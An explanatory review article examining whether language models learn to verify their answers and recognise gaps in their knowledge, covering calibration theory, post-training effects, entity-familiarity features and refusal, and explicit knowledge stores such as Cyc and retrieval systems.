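# Do AI systems learn to check themselves and know their own gaps, or do they need explicit knowledge stores?

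## What the question is and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next fragment of text from a very large body of writing. It stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. These models answer questions, write software and prove theorems, but they produce false statements as fluently as true ones. How far people can rely on them depends largely on two abilities, verification and coverage awareness. Verification is judging whether an answer or reasoning step is correct, including one's own. Coverage awareness is knowing which questions one's knowledge can answer and how much one knows about a subject.

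Researchers disagree about where these abilities come from. Some expect large-scale learning to produce both. Others think the abilities require a separate collection of facts that people and programs can look up, inspect and correct. On a mixed view, the network learns the skills and the collection holds the facts.

### One question put to two systems

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

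Now suppose a second system looks the person up in a table of birthdays before it answers. For this system, checking an answer means comparing "3 July" with the entry in the table and, if necessary, comparing the entry with the document it came from. Noticing a gap means finding no entry. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme version, a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" to any question that neither can answer. It never makes up a birthday, but it cannot do most of what people want a language model for.

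Both tasks are harder for the plain model. Someone can ask it whether 3 July is correct, but it has only the weights that produced that date. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not retained the date has no more basis for judging it than for producing it. To notice the gap, the model would need an internal signal that the person is unfamiliar, and that signal would have to affect its reply. The three different dates also suggest that something is missing, but a user would have to ask repeatedly to see them.

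The comparison makes the second system look slightly better than it is. Many lookup systems search by similarity instead of by exact name. They turn the question into a list of numbers, called a vector, and fetch the entry with the nearest vector. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* notes that such a search may fetch the wrong item when several lie close together. Some entry is also always nearest, even when the right one is absent, so the system can return an empty result only if it applies a further test, such as a minimum similarity.

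### Where the knowledge sits

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, trained only to predict text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, often by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded kinds of output more likely. An ability that a finished chatbot has may come from either stage.

Parametric knowledge is the set of facts held in a network's weights, with no separate record of each. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, point out that these facts are entangled with what the network has learned about language, so any single fact is hard to trace, change or remove. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls this knowledge a "hazy recollection" of the training text. Patel roughly estimated that a version of the Llama 3 model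 with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text), has about 0.07 bits of weight storage for each training token. He compared this with the roughly 320 kilobytes per token that the same model sets aside when it reads a document at the time of answering, some 35 million times as much. These figures don't directly measure accuracy, but they give a reason why a model tends to do better with a text it is reading than from memory.

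An explicit knowledge store is a collection of separately stored facts or documents that people or programs can look up, inspect, change and delete. In *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) require that the knowledge be separable from the system that produced it and open to direct reading, citation and revision. They propose that each record also include the conditions under which its content holds, its source, and its status, including a confidence level and whether someone observed the fact or inferred it. The store would then hold some information about its own reliability, but they add that the format doesn't guarantee this information is correct, since merging or revising records can leave it wrong.

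### Having one ability without the other

A model can have either verification or coverage awareness without the other. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with false claims. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 could identify 87%. Both models could therefore verify their answers fairly well, but this did not stop them from answering wrongly in the first place. Both are long out of date, but a model doesn't have to be good to show that the two abilities are separate.

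The reverse case appears earlier, in *Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001). Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and a founder of reinforcement learning, complained that large knowledge bases contain statements such as "Birds have wings" but have no means of verifying them. He had in mind systems like Cyc, a collection of common-sense knowledge that its staff have written by hand over four decades. A query can show whether Cyc has anything on birds, but not whether that information is true. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe a Cyc tool that alerts staff when a new assertion appears to contradict an existing one, but statements can be consistent and still be false.

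Several measures recur in the experiments. Calibration is agreement between stated or implied confidence and the share of answers that are right. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A calibrated model can still be ignorant. If it is asked for a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates an equal chance, its confidence is exactly right, but almost every date it names will be wrong. Abstention is declining to answer because one does not know. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 10, its rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them.

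### Two senses of emergence

People who expect AI systems to learn these abilities often say the abilities "emerge", which can mean two things. Emergence as a by-product means that an ability appears although training did not target it. Emergence with scale means that larger models have an ability that small ones lack.

In the Communications of the ACM article, the philosopher Ben Levinstein claims that language models form partial models of the world as a by-product of pretraining, which aims only at finding probable words. The article describes two experiments that illustrate how partial these models can be. Keyon Vafa and coworkers trained a model on New York taxi journeys. It produced usable routes, but the street map they reconstructed from its internal state had flyovers and connections that do not exist in Manhattan, and the model proposed impossible routes when the prompt included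 closures or diversions. Charles Jin trained a model on small robot-control programs. Midway through training, it had learned the language's syntax, but its programs failed to control the robot properly. About three-quarters of the way through, it was writing correct programs for more than 90% of prompts.

Evidence that an ability emerges with scale has to come from models of several sizes that developers trained in the same way. Jin's result can be mistaken for such evidence because the ability appears late and fairly suddenly, but it appears within a single training run, which can't show whether a smaller network would also have learned it. To show that an ability is a by-product, researchers need a model whose training did not reward it, usually a base model. Suppose developers reward a family of models for saying "I don't know" at the right moments, and only the largest learns to do it.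 The ability would then have emerged with scale, but it would not be a by-product, because training rewarded it directly.

### What may be added to a base model

"Learned" and "stored" are the ends of a range. Between a bare base model and a database there are several things that developers can add, and it helps to set them out as a ladder:

1. Nothing. The base model runs as pretraining left it.
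2. Post-training. Developers reward right answers, useful checking or well-placed abstention. Everything the model has learned is still in its weights.
3. A readout of internal signals. Researchers train a probe, a small separate program that reads the network's internal activity and predicts, say, whether an answer is right. The probe may solve the task by itself instead of reading the model's solution. Jin tested for this by altering the meaning of the robot commands. The probe did not adapt to the altered meanings, which suggests that it had been reading something the model was already tracking.
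4. A learned memory inside the network. Extra layers or tables of vectors give the model more room for facts, and training fills them. Feldman and colleagues note that such memories can improve factual accuracy but that nobody can directly inspect or edit them.
5. An external store that people can read. The usual form is retrieval-augmented generation: software looks up documents and gives them to the model before it answers.

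The claim that AI systems require explicit knowledge stores is about external stores only. If a base model fails where a post-trained one succeeds, that is evidence against the ability emerging as a by-product in that case, but it is not evidence that a store is needed. Success with a probe or a learned memory isn't either. Showing that a store is required means showing that the other additions are not enough, which is much harder than showing that a store helps.

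Gao and colleagues do not consider a collection of vectors a store of readable records merely because someone can update it without retraining the model. The store in *Co-LMLM* is a hybrid that uses vectors as search keys, with each key leading to a piece of ordinary text backed by a source document. It belongs with the external stores because people can inspect and correct the facts in it.

Some additions do not fit on the ladder. AlphaProof, Google's mathematics system, writes proofs in the formal language Lean, and a separate program checks them and rejects the faulty ones. This check happens outside the network but uses no library of facts about the world. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, proposes a broader addition, a control layer above the language model that tests whether its reasoning supports its answer, keeps a record of earlier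 commitments and contradictions, and decides when to assert, revise or refuse. If Chang is right, training alone is not enough, but the missing piece need not be a store of facts.

### The three views

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), the classic text for general learning, argues from history. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built in human knowledge of the task, which helped at first and then reached a plateau. The breakthrough came from methods that used ever more computation for search and learning. Sutton thinks this happened because the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so designers should build in methods that discover those contents rather than the contents themselves. A hand-made store of facts, or a hand-made list of what a system does not know, looks like the same mistake.

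The lesson supports language models less clearly than their supporters tend to assume. Chang describes a scaling view, on which present designs may need only more computation, data and refinement, and a reasoning-model view, which adds longer written reasoning and reinforcement learning. Sutton holds neither. In *Richard Sutton*, his interview with Patel, he allowed that language models exploit massive computation, but he also called them a way of putting in human knowledge and objected that predicting text supplies no ground truth about the right thing to say. Patel answered that models with gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad do seem to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton replied that mathematics is a matter of computation, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the world from experience. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard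 Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a talk in which he credited AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code with true discovery, because a proof check or a test run evaluates what they produce. Since 2001 he has held that a system can maintain only the knowledge it can verify for itself. He therefore opposes hand-maintained stores, but he also disagrees with anyone who expects verification to emerge from text prediction.

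Lenat and Marcus argue for explicit knowledge stores. Their sixteen requirements for a trustworthy AI include having a realistic model of what it does and does not know, having access to the origin of each fact, and not offering wild guesses as readily as well-supported conclusions. They say that Cyc makes both its knowledge and its reasoning explicit, and that language models do neither. Cyc's answers come with the full chain of reasoning steps and the source of every fact and rule used. Lenat and Marcus also insist on distinguishing between failing to conclude that something is true and concluding that it is false, which matters for coverage awareness.

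A store of this kind can also infer facts that nobody typed in. Telling Cyc that a moose is not a mouse, and doing the same for every other pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take around a hundred million separate statements. Its staff instead linked it to the biological classification of species and added a single rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one falls under the other. But most of Cyc's premises are usually true but have exceptions, so a long chain of sound steps can still end in an error. Lenat and Marcus accept this. They propose using logic and language models to check each other, and conclude that any trustworthy general AI will have to combine the two.

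The mixed view starts from a different complaint, that language models remember too much. Karpathy told Patel that pretraining does two unrelated things. It picks up knowledge and builds the machinery for solving problems. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion weights, which would look facts up and which "knows that it doesn't know". He would keep some knowledge, because a model needs it to think without looking everything up.

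*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) turned a version of this idea into a training method that moves facts about people, places and other entities into a database, and *Co-LMLM* extends the method to facts in free text. During pretraining, Feldman and colleagues exclude the words of each marked fact from the prediction task, so the network isn't trained to memorise them. It is trained to produce a marker where a fact belongs, which triggers a search when the model is in use. The model therefore learns when to look up facts, even though the facts themselves are stored outside it. Coverage awareness in such a system is divided between the network, which has to recognise that it needs a fact, and the search, which has to establish whether the store contains it.

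## How calibration can arise from predicting text

Base models contain usable information about how likely their answers are to be right, even though ordinary pretraining doesn't directly train them to recognise when they need to look something up.

### Early evidence that models can judge themselves

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four base models built by Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion weights. They first asked the models multiple-choice questions and compared the probability each model gave to an answer letter with how often that letter was correct. Larger models were better calibrated. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", even the largest model became less accurate and less well calibrated.

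They then tested whether the model could verify its own answers. After the model answered a question, they showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "True", which they named P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. With twenty examples it became reasonably well calibrated, and it improved further on short-answer tasks when the model also saw several of its other attempts. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

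Their measure of coverage awareness was P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which the model did need training to estimate from the question alone. For each trivia question, the team sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "known" and 10 labelled "unknown" to the training data. They then trained the model, with an extra output, to predict the label. The score was how often a question the model could answer received a higher P(IK) than one it could not, where guessing gives 0.5. The largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions. With no further training, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on completing stories. Larger models did better on new kinds of task, but the probabilities there were often badly calibrated, mostly too low.

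A model could do well on P(IK) by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

Nobody trained the models to produce P(True), so it is the better evidence that calibration can emerge as a by-product. But these experiments did not explain why predicting text should produce calibration, especially when an answer is a whole sentence instead of a single letter.

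### Reading confidence from repeated answers

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation. The researchers ask a model the same question many times, with the usual randomness in its output, and group the answers by meaning, rather than asking the model how sure it is. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go into one group. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. If 35 of 50 answers mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the model's answer is Paris with 70% confidence.

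The formal definition uses the model's exact probabilities, which the 50 samples estimate. For a question, let *c* be the total probability of all answers in the largest group. Let *a* be 1 if the correct answer belongs to that group and 0 if it does not. The model is confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if, for every value of *c* that occurs,

E[*a* − *c* | *c*] = 0.

This definition means that among all questions where the largest group has 70% of the probability, that group is right 70% of the time. It covers only the model's top answer. The theory doesn't predict full calibration, a much stronger condition that also requires the probabilities of other answers, such as Rome and Berlin, to be right.

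### Why training should remove a calibration error

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that followed. The loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a large set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Counting just two outcomes, the top group and everything else, its expected loss is

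−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats.

If it lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would be

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats.

The model can achieve this reduction in loss without learning new facts or finding out which of its answers are wrong. It only needs to multiply the probability of every answer in the top group by about 0.64, then rescale all the probabilities so they add up to one. Answers within a group keep their relative probabilities, so the loss on the full text falls by the same 0.023 nats.

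Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this holds in general for all adjustments that scale the top group up or down by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence. A model is perfectly confidence-calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers its expected loss. As the scaling begins, the loss changes at a rate equal to the gap between confidence and accuracy, so if the gap is 10 points, a small step in the right direction must lower the loss. If the gap is zero at every confidence level, no step helps, because the loss curve is bowl-shaped and the model is already at the bottom.

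They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if these adjustments could reduce its loss very little. When the gap between confidence and accuracy is small, the possible reduction is roughly proportional to the square of that gap. A model that is 62% confident but right 60% of the time would reduce its average loss by less than 0.001 nats by correcting itself, so it is reasonable to expect training to produce good but not perfect calibration.

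### What the model has to predict before it writes

The theorem describes a model that can't be improved further in this way, but it doesn't show that pretraining produces one. The argument needs two more steps to show that, and both are partly conjecture.

One assumption is that by the end of pretraining, the network has learned any adjustment that lowers its loss and that it could readily learn. Nakkiran and colleagues find this plausible because the model doesn't have to be the best possible, only to have no simple improvement left. An earlier theorem by Jarosław Błasiok and coworkers supports a related claim about idealised training, but nobody has proved it for real language models.

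The other link is whether these adjustments are easy to learn. The adjustment applies to whole answers, but a language model writes one token at a time. To lower its confidence in Paris from 70% to 60%, it has to change the probability of its first token. The correct multiplier for a token, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, is 1 − 0.36*g*, where *g* is the chance that an answer continuing with that token will mean Paris. For "Paris" itself, *g* is about 1, so the multiplier is 0.64. For "Rome", *g* is about 0, so the multiplier is 1. "The" could begin either answer, so if *g* is 0.7, the multiplier is 0.75.

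The model can therefore adjust its confidence only if it can estimate how likely it is to give each possible answer, starting before it has written anything. It doesn't have to know which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates, a small additional circuit is enough to make the adjustment, but not that training will produce it.

This requirement makes the theory testable. A model can probably predict what it will say about the capital of France, but it usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before working through it. Step-by-step reasoning may therefore break calibration. The theory also gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which optimises something other than cross-entropy loss.

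### What the tests found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, from families including Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. They tested base models and instruction-tuned models, which developers post-train to follow requests. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, one at grade-school level and one mainly at competition level, and two trivia datasets, one deliberately hard. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence or, for mathematics only, with step-by-step reasoning. The team sampled 50 answers to each question and measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

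Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. The results for three Qwen3 models on the competition-level mathematics set are typical of the base models:

| Calibration error | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, step by step | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruction-tuned, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
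| Instruction-tuned, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruction-tuned, step by step | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The errors near 0.95 would mean almost total confidence in answers that were almost all wrong. They probably reflect the answer format more than what the models know, since Qwen models sometimes began to reason when told to give only the answer. In the other rows, base models were off by two or three points when they answered directly and by more than twenty when they reasoned first. With reasoning, the instruction-tuned models were better calibrated than the base models, so post-training doesn't always make calibration worse.

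Reasoning often made the base models underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts were wrong, so the share of attempts that gave this answer was lower than its accuracy. This is still a calibration error, but it is much less harmful to users than overconfidence.

The team also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained these weights to predict the distribution of the original model's answers from the question alone. The original model tended to be well calibrated where this was easy to learn, but was poorly calibrated where it was hard, mainly with step-by-step reasoning. This supports the theory, but it is a correlation across 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset.

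Base models that answered directly showed no relation between calibration error and accuracy, which the team used as a stand-in for scale. Some models with under a billion weights were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size, but they measured P(True), which requires a model to understand a question about its own answer. Semantic confidence only requires the model to keep answering. Semantic calibration therefore seems to emerge as a by-product of predicting text, without depending on scale.

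### How post-training changes calibration

Reinforcement learning can damage calibration. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and, on the evidence, the first has a 60% chance of being right. A calibrated model gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. If it scores one point for each correct answer, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always giving the first answer raises the expected score to 0.6, so training pushes the model towards apparent certainty. Under cross-entropy loss, that certainty would incur a severe penalty whenever the second answer was right. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, make the same criticism of the right-or-wrong rewards common in training reasoning models, which carry no extra penalty for a confident mistake.

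In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the calibration of six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. They used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and took confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised calibration error by 0.13. Putting the question in the usual chat format added almost 0.03 to the error. In the larger Qwen3 model, for example, the error rose from 0.04 to 0.11 with instruction tuning, and to 0.14 with the chat format.

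The researchers also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They placed identical answers in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation, then asked the models how likely each answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's part, depending on how they asked. Presenting a model's answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

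Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, should in theory be safer for calibration than reinforcement learning because it keeps the cross-entropy loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models descended from the same Mistral base model and found that the supervised version stayed better calibrated than one further trained on preferences between answers. But *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can degrade calibration too. The theory allows for this because it predicts calibration only on questions similar to the training data, and fine-tuning datasets are much narrower than pretraining text. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty, reduced calibration error for every model and dataset in that study with little loss of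 accuracy.

Some of the damage can be reversed. Kadavath and colleagues found that a chat model trained by reinforcement learning looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. Raising the temperature spreads probability more evenly over the possible outputs. *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* (Lamb et al., 2025) reports that a single temperature adjustment also improves calibration at the level of meaning.

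Rescaling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if both receive almost the same score. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested up to 20 models on science and mathematics questions and found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one answer letter, whatever the question. Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral had the same problem, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 largely avoided it.

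However, agreement between repeated final answers remained well calibrated in their tests, even in instruction-tuned and reasoning models that wrote long solutions. This is the best evidence that post-training often hides a model's uncertainty without destroying it. It conflicts less with Nakkiran and colleagues' results than it appears to, because their instruction-tuned Qwen3 models also did best when they reasoned before answering. Müller and colleagues also summarised calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even if a model is overconfident by a constant amount. These results don't show that post-training or reasoning always breaks calibration, but neither leaves it dependable.

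### What a calibrated model may still not know

Calibration is an average over a set of questions, so a model's overconfidence about medicine and underconfidence about sport could cancel out. Its 70% confidence would then be accurate across all the questions but too high for the medical ones. The result also depends on which questions researchers choose. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on a test built from common misconceptions, because its questions are deliberately unlike the text that models learn from. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested 16 pretrained models on facts about how things are related and found most of them overconfident. The best-calibrated scores factored in whether a model's judgement changed when the researchers rephrased the statement.

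Agreement among a model's answers also fails to indicate correctness when the model repeats the same mistake. If it has learned a false date and gives that date 50 times out of 50, its semantic confidence is 100%. Calibration on the whole set limits how often this can happen but doesn't identify the false date, whereas checking a source document could.

A user who sees only one answer gets none of this information. Müller and colleagues needed ten samples per question and Nakkiran and colleagues fifty, and the computation required rises in proportion to the number of samples. A program must also decide which answers mean the same thing, which is easy for numbers but hard for open-ended explanations.

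A model can also be calibrated while knowing almost nothing, for example if it gives every birthday an equal chance. Its low confidence doesn't by itself lead it to say "I don't know", and scoring rules that reward guessing discourage that answer.

### Training models to state their confidence

A model could report its confidence along with its answer, but pretraining doesn't seem to teach it to do this well. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their base models to state their confidence as a percentage, calibration errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.52, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 for the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters. The comparison is slightly unfair to the stated percentages because the models had to rate three wrong options for every right one, although the letter probabilities covered the same options. Kissling and colleagues likewise found that even the largest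 models they tested did not accurately capture what expressions of confidence mean. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) notes that stated scores often change with the wording of the prompt and may stay overconfident unless developers train the model further.

Recent work separates two goals for such training: factual calibration, which compares confidence with how often the answers are right, and faithful calibration, which compares the confidence a model expresses with its intrinsic confidence. Researchers usually estimate intrinsic confidence from agreement among the model's own samples. The formula in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) takes the gap between expressed and intrinsic confidence for each sentence, averages the gaps and subtracts the average from 1. If a reply has two sentences, both worded with 90%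 confidence, and the model's samples support one at 90% and the other at 50%, the gaps are 0 and 0.4 and the reply scores 0.8. A model that always gives the same false date and sounds certain would still score 1.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven models on five datasets and found that reasoning training alone did not make models express their confidence more faithfully than comparable models without it. Three ways of estimating intrinsic confidence also gave different results on the same written reasoning. A model may have no single internal level of confidence to report, in which case how faithful it appears depends partly on the measure used.

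Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, directly trained a model to express its uncertainty faithfully. The model writes several answers to a question and attaches a confidence score to each sentence. Training rewards scores that closely match the agreement among the answers. It also rewards correct answers, factual calibration and the right format, so that the model can't gain faithfulness by giving those up.

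The new element is a second judgement. The model also predicts what share of its confidence scores will turn out to be faithful, *F*pred, and the program compares this with the actual share, *F*gold. It then calculates

*Z* = 1 − (*F*pred − *F*gold)².

If the model predicts 90% and the true figure is 50%, *Z* is 0.84. For answers with above-average faithfulness, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of the training signal by 1 + *Z*. An accurate self-assessment can therefore double that part, but it can't make up for poor confidence scores. In a separate stage, another language model turns the numbers into phrases that express doubt and fits them into the text.

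Liu and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on ten tasks. Their method improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning and preserved accuracy. Human judges preferred its expressions of uncertainty to those of the strongest alternative, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness, in an average of 96% of comparisons.

This result shows that a model can learn to state in a single reply the confidence that otherwise takes many samples to measure, with no store of facts. Because it comes from post-training, it doesn't show that faithful reporting emerges as a by-product of predicting text. The target is also largely the model's agreement with itself, so the model can still state high confidence in a falsehood it repeats consistently.

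## How a model registers what it knows about a subject

Calibration concerns a model's answers, while coverage awareness also concerns whole subjects, such as a person or a place. A network can register that a name is familiar even though it has no list of its facts.

### Familiarity without recall

People often recognise a colleague at a conference but can't recall their name. *The amygdala is not necessary for the familiarity aspect of recognition memory* uses this example to distinguish familiarity, which is quick and vague, from recollection, which is slower and brings back details. The dominant theory of human recognition memory treats them as two separate processes.

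Recognizing a pattern takes less storage than recalling it, as a simple artificial network called a Hopfield network shows. It has *N* units, each on or off, and a weighted connection between every pair. It stores a pattern by adjusting the weights, so all its patterns share them. To test whether a pattern is familiar, a program only has to add up how well each pair of units agrees with the connection between them, and stored patterns tend to have higher totals. According to *Attractor Metabolic Networks*, such a network can reproduce about 0.138*N* complete patterns, but the number it can distinguish from new ones grows with *N*². A network with ten times as many units can therefore recall ten times as many patterns and recognize a hundred times as many.

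A rough count of information explains the difference. The network has about *N*²/2 connections. Reproducing a pattern requires *N* on-or-off values, while recognising it requires only one yes or no, so the same connections can support far more recognition than recall. Language models are designed differently, so these figures don't apply to them. But recognition could still require less information than recall, which would allow a model to register a name even if it has retained few of the facts that came with it.

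### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a signal of this kind in Google's Gemma 2 models. They had the models complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. They then studied the network's activity at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity down into many features, few of which are active at once.

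Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. The best of them worked for all four kinds of subject. The known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect behaviour by changing them. The chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model originally refused to answer some of 100 questions about unknown names. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model refused nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce the feature, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but led the model to invent details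 about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1.

The features also influence recall. Some of the network's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, carry facts from a name to the point where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made them attend less to known names too.

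The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the features they revealed controlled refusals in the chat model. This is good evidence that the familiarity signal emerges as a by-product of predicting text, and that post-training then connects it to refusal. The signal has only a limited effect on what the model reports about itself. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the unaltered chat model whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it still leaned towards "yes".

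### How a familiar name can set off a false answer

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how such features interact in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model and published the results in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. A familiar name activates known-entity features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer. Otherwise, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines.

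The researchers' main example was Michael Batkin, an unknown name. Haiku, run as a base model, completed a sentence about the sport he plays with "pickleball". As an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. When the researchers activated the known-entity features, the assistant named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in a question about Michael Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

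This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. Haiku was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy and named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Haiku also declined to name a Karpathy paper when the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough. Recognising his name had apparently switched off the refusal, even though the model could not give a correct title.

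The account is incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to make large changes relative to the features' normal activity, and the evidence comes from a handful of prompts.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes from this work that the mechanism that recognises a name appears to operate separately from those that retrieve facts about it. A model could therefore decline to answer questions about the right names without examining what it has stored about them. The recognition mechanism also doesn't depend on the facts being right. A forum post on *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that it still worked when the model, prompted in Arabic, placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

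### Recognition without reliable facts

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and accuracy on the same names in four Polish chat models with 1.5 billion to 11 billion weights. The study used well-known, obscure and invented names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and measured how concentrated the network's activity was before the model began to answer. This measure separated well-known from invented names with a score of at least 0.95 in every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It separated well-known from obscure names about as well, so it was not merely detecting made-up words.

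Accuracy was much lower and depended heavily on size. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of 42 well-known athletes and had another language model judge them. The four models, from smallest to largest, got all five answers right for 0, 2, 10 and 19 athletes. Many wrong answers identified the athlete correctly but added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The judge was harsh and also failed some answers that a length limit had cut short, but under a softer standard the counts still rose steeply with size, from 6 for the smallest model to 16, 24 and 33 for the others. So the smallest model could recognise these athletes almost perfectly but rarely described them correctly.

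These models also almost never used the signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the models refused twice and hedged once.

A second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), tested twelve chat models, and only Gemma-4-12B tended to refuse. Shifting that model's internal activity towards "unfamiliar" at a single layer raised its refusal rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%. Shifting it towards "familiar" lowered the rate on unknown names from 73% to zero. All four model families carried information about familiarity, so the difference in refusals comes mainly from what post-training taught the models to do with it.

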